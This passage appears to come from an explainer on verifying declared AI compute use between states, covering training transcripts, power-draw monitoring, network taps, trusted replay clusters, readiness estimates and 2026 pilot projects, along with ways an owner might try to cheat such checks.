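- The verifier assumes that the declared work ran as efficiently as it reasonably could, and accepts only the hours it should have taken. An honest but inefficient owner would then have hours it can't explain, so the verifier might have to help it improve.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used and compares it with the declared work. This is complicated because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵.
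- The verifier checks whether the chips' power use or data traffic follows the pattern expected from the declared work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of the last approach. A sensor recorded the current drawn by a GPU for 23.4 hours in total, covering idle time, training and inference (the use of a finished model). A statistical model fitted only to idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also detected, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference.

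The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate per GPU, a 16,384-GPU cluster would produce about 45,000 false alarms a day. The result also depends on an honest reference recording. When the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. And because the test treated all training as forbidden, it doesn't show that power readings can distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones.

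*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. The verifier needs a replay or a cryptographic proof for that. Power readings and transcripts are therefore most useful together, since the readings help bound total compute and the transcripts show how much of it the declared runs used. Baker and colleagues add that an owner who has to account for all their chips has less spare compute for forgeries.

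### Moving the checks off the chip

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware that developers can't secretly alter. The owner has unlimited access to the chip. Shavit accepts that a capable state could defeat the chip's protections, but expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. Attacks that leave no damage are more dangerous. For example, a chipmaker cooperating with the owner could give the firmware a hidden way to switch off the snapshots.

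Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their report, a working paper for the research institute RAND, divides the verifier's task into four parts:

1. Check that the owner really did the work it declared.
2. Check that this work followed the rules.
3. Check that known data centers did no other large-scale work.
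4. Check that there are no hidden data centers.

Replaying parts of a transcript helps with the first of the four. A cheater will target whichever one the verifier checks least well, so even a perfect transcript protocol is of little use if the checks on the other three are weak.

The report describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, as Shavit proposed. Two use separate devices that record data traffic or measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret, though a state might hide a project by using a small, loyal team.

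Baker and colleagues also warn about forgeries in the training code. A developer could declare a "training" program that just copies finished weights out of the data file. Every replay would match because it would copy the same weights. They suggest that developers submit separate code for the loss, the gradient and the update, so that the verifier can replace the developer's gradient calculation with its own.

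#### A replay that both sides can trust

A state won't hand its best model to a rival for checking. Shavit therefore suggests a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines with no outside connection. At first, the developer reports only hashes of its transcript. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes of the parts it wants to check, and the developer supplies the matching files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, replays the segments, compares the result with the chip's snapshot, and reports only whether the transcript passed.

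In the version by Baker and colleagues, the verifier provides and runs the machines, while the developer guards the room and controls what leaves it. Exact replay is most efficient on the developer's own type of GPU, but the verifier may suspect that this type has a backdoor. Emulating the GPU in software would avoid this problem, but an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000-fold.

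*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) advises against trying to build chips that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computer to the developer's site. Both computers receive the same files and repeat the same work, and no verdict leaves the site unless their outputs match.

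The evidence in this design comes mainly from network taps, devices on the cables that hash all traffic into and out of a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes but can later demand the data behind a random sample of them. The cryptographic design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses a similar device, but on traffic between machines during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a tap for the boundary of a whole data center but leaves the replay and the search for hidden connections to other work.

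Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional addition. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one such check. At random times, the verifier asks a GPU to compute a hash from data that should already be in its memory. The answer takes longer if the GPU has to fetch the data from elsewhere, so the test might expose a chip that had moved its declared weights out to make room for secret ones. Unlike a snapshot, it wouldn't reveal what the secret weights were.

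### Estimates of readiness and the pilots of 2026

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible the main components were and how long they would take to develop:

| Component | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Adding up declared chip use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Partial replay in a trusted data center | Medium | 1–5 years |
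| Secure monitoring hardware in or beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |

The last of these needs no transcripts. Inspectors would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text could still get in and out, so the chips could serve a chatbot, but the groups couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to train a large model together by the usual methods. At the speed Meta reported, one group could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The owner would need transcripts only for the remaining chips. But better methods for training over slow connections could make these limits ineffective.

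In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

Engineers began testing parts of such systems in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. The documentation of *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a network tap, reports that Amodo had listed 17 strands of engineering work for its approach and rated only four as active.

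These are useful tests of components, but a rack is much smaller than a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. As Amodo describes them, neither project links snapshots on the chips to the transcript of a large training run.

### Accounting for inference

Many AI chips run inference, answering users' questions, instead of training, and a developer could disguise training as inference. Shavit suggests using snapshots to detect this too. During inference the weights don't change, so every snapshot should match the final weights of a model with a verified transcript. If two snapshots of the same supposedly finished model differ, the chip may have been training it.

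A snapshot identifies the model but not what it output or how much. The chips could have been answering customers or generating training data for another model, and generating training data may count towards a compute limit. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier replay a random sample of prompts and compare the answers. The operator would have to store users' prompts, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the checks inside a trusted cluster to protect privacy.

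*AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting report from the research organization FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. Such proof would also be commercially useful, since customers could check that they are using the same model that outside experts tested. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to that model. The signatures would show which model produced each answer, but an operator would still have to show how much chip time the answers took.
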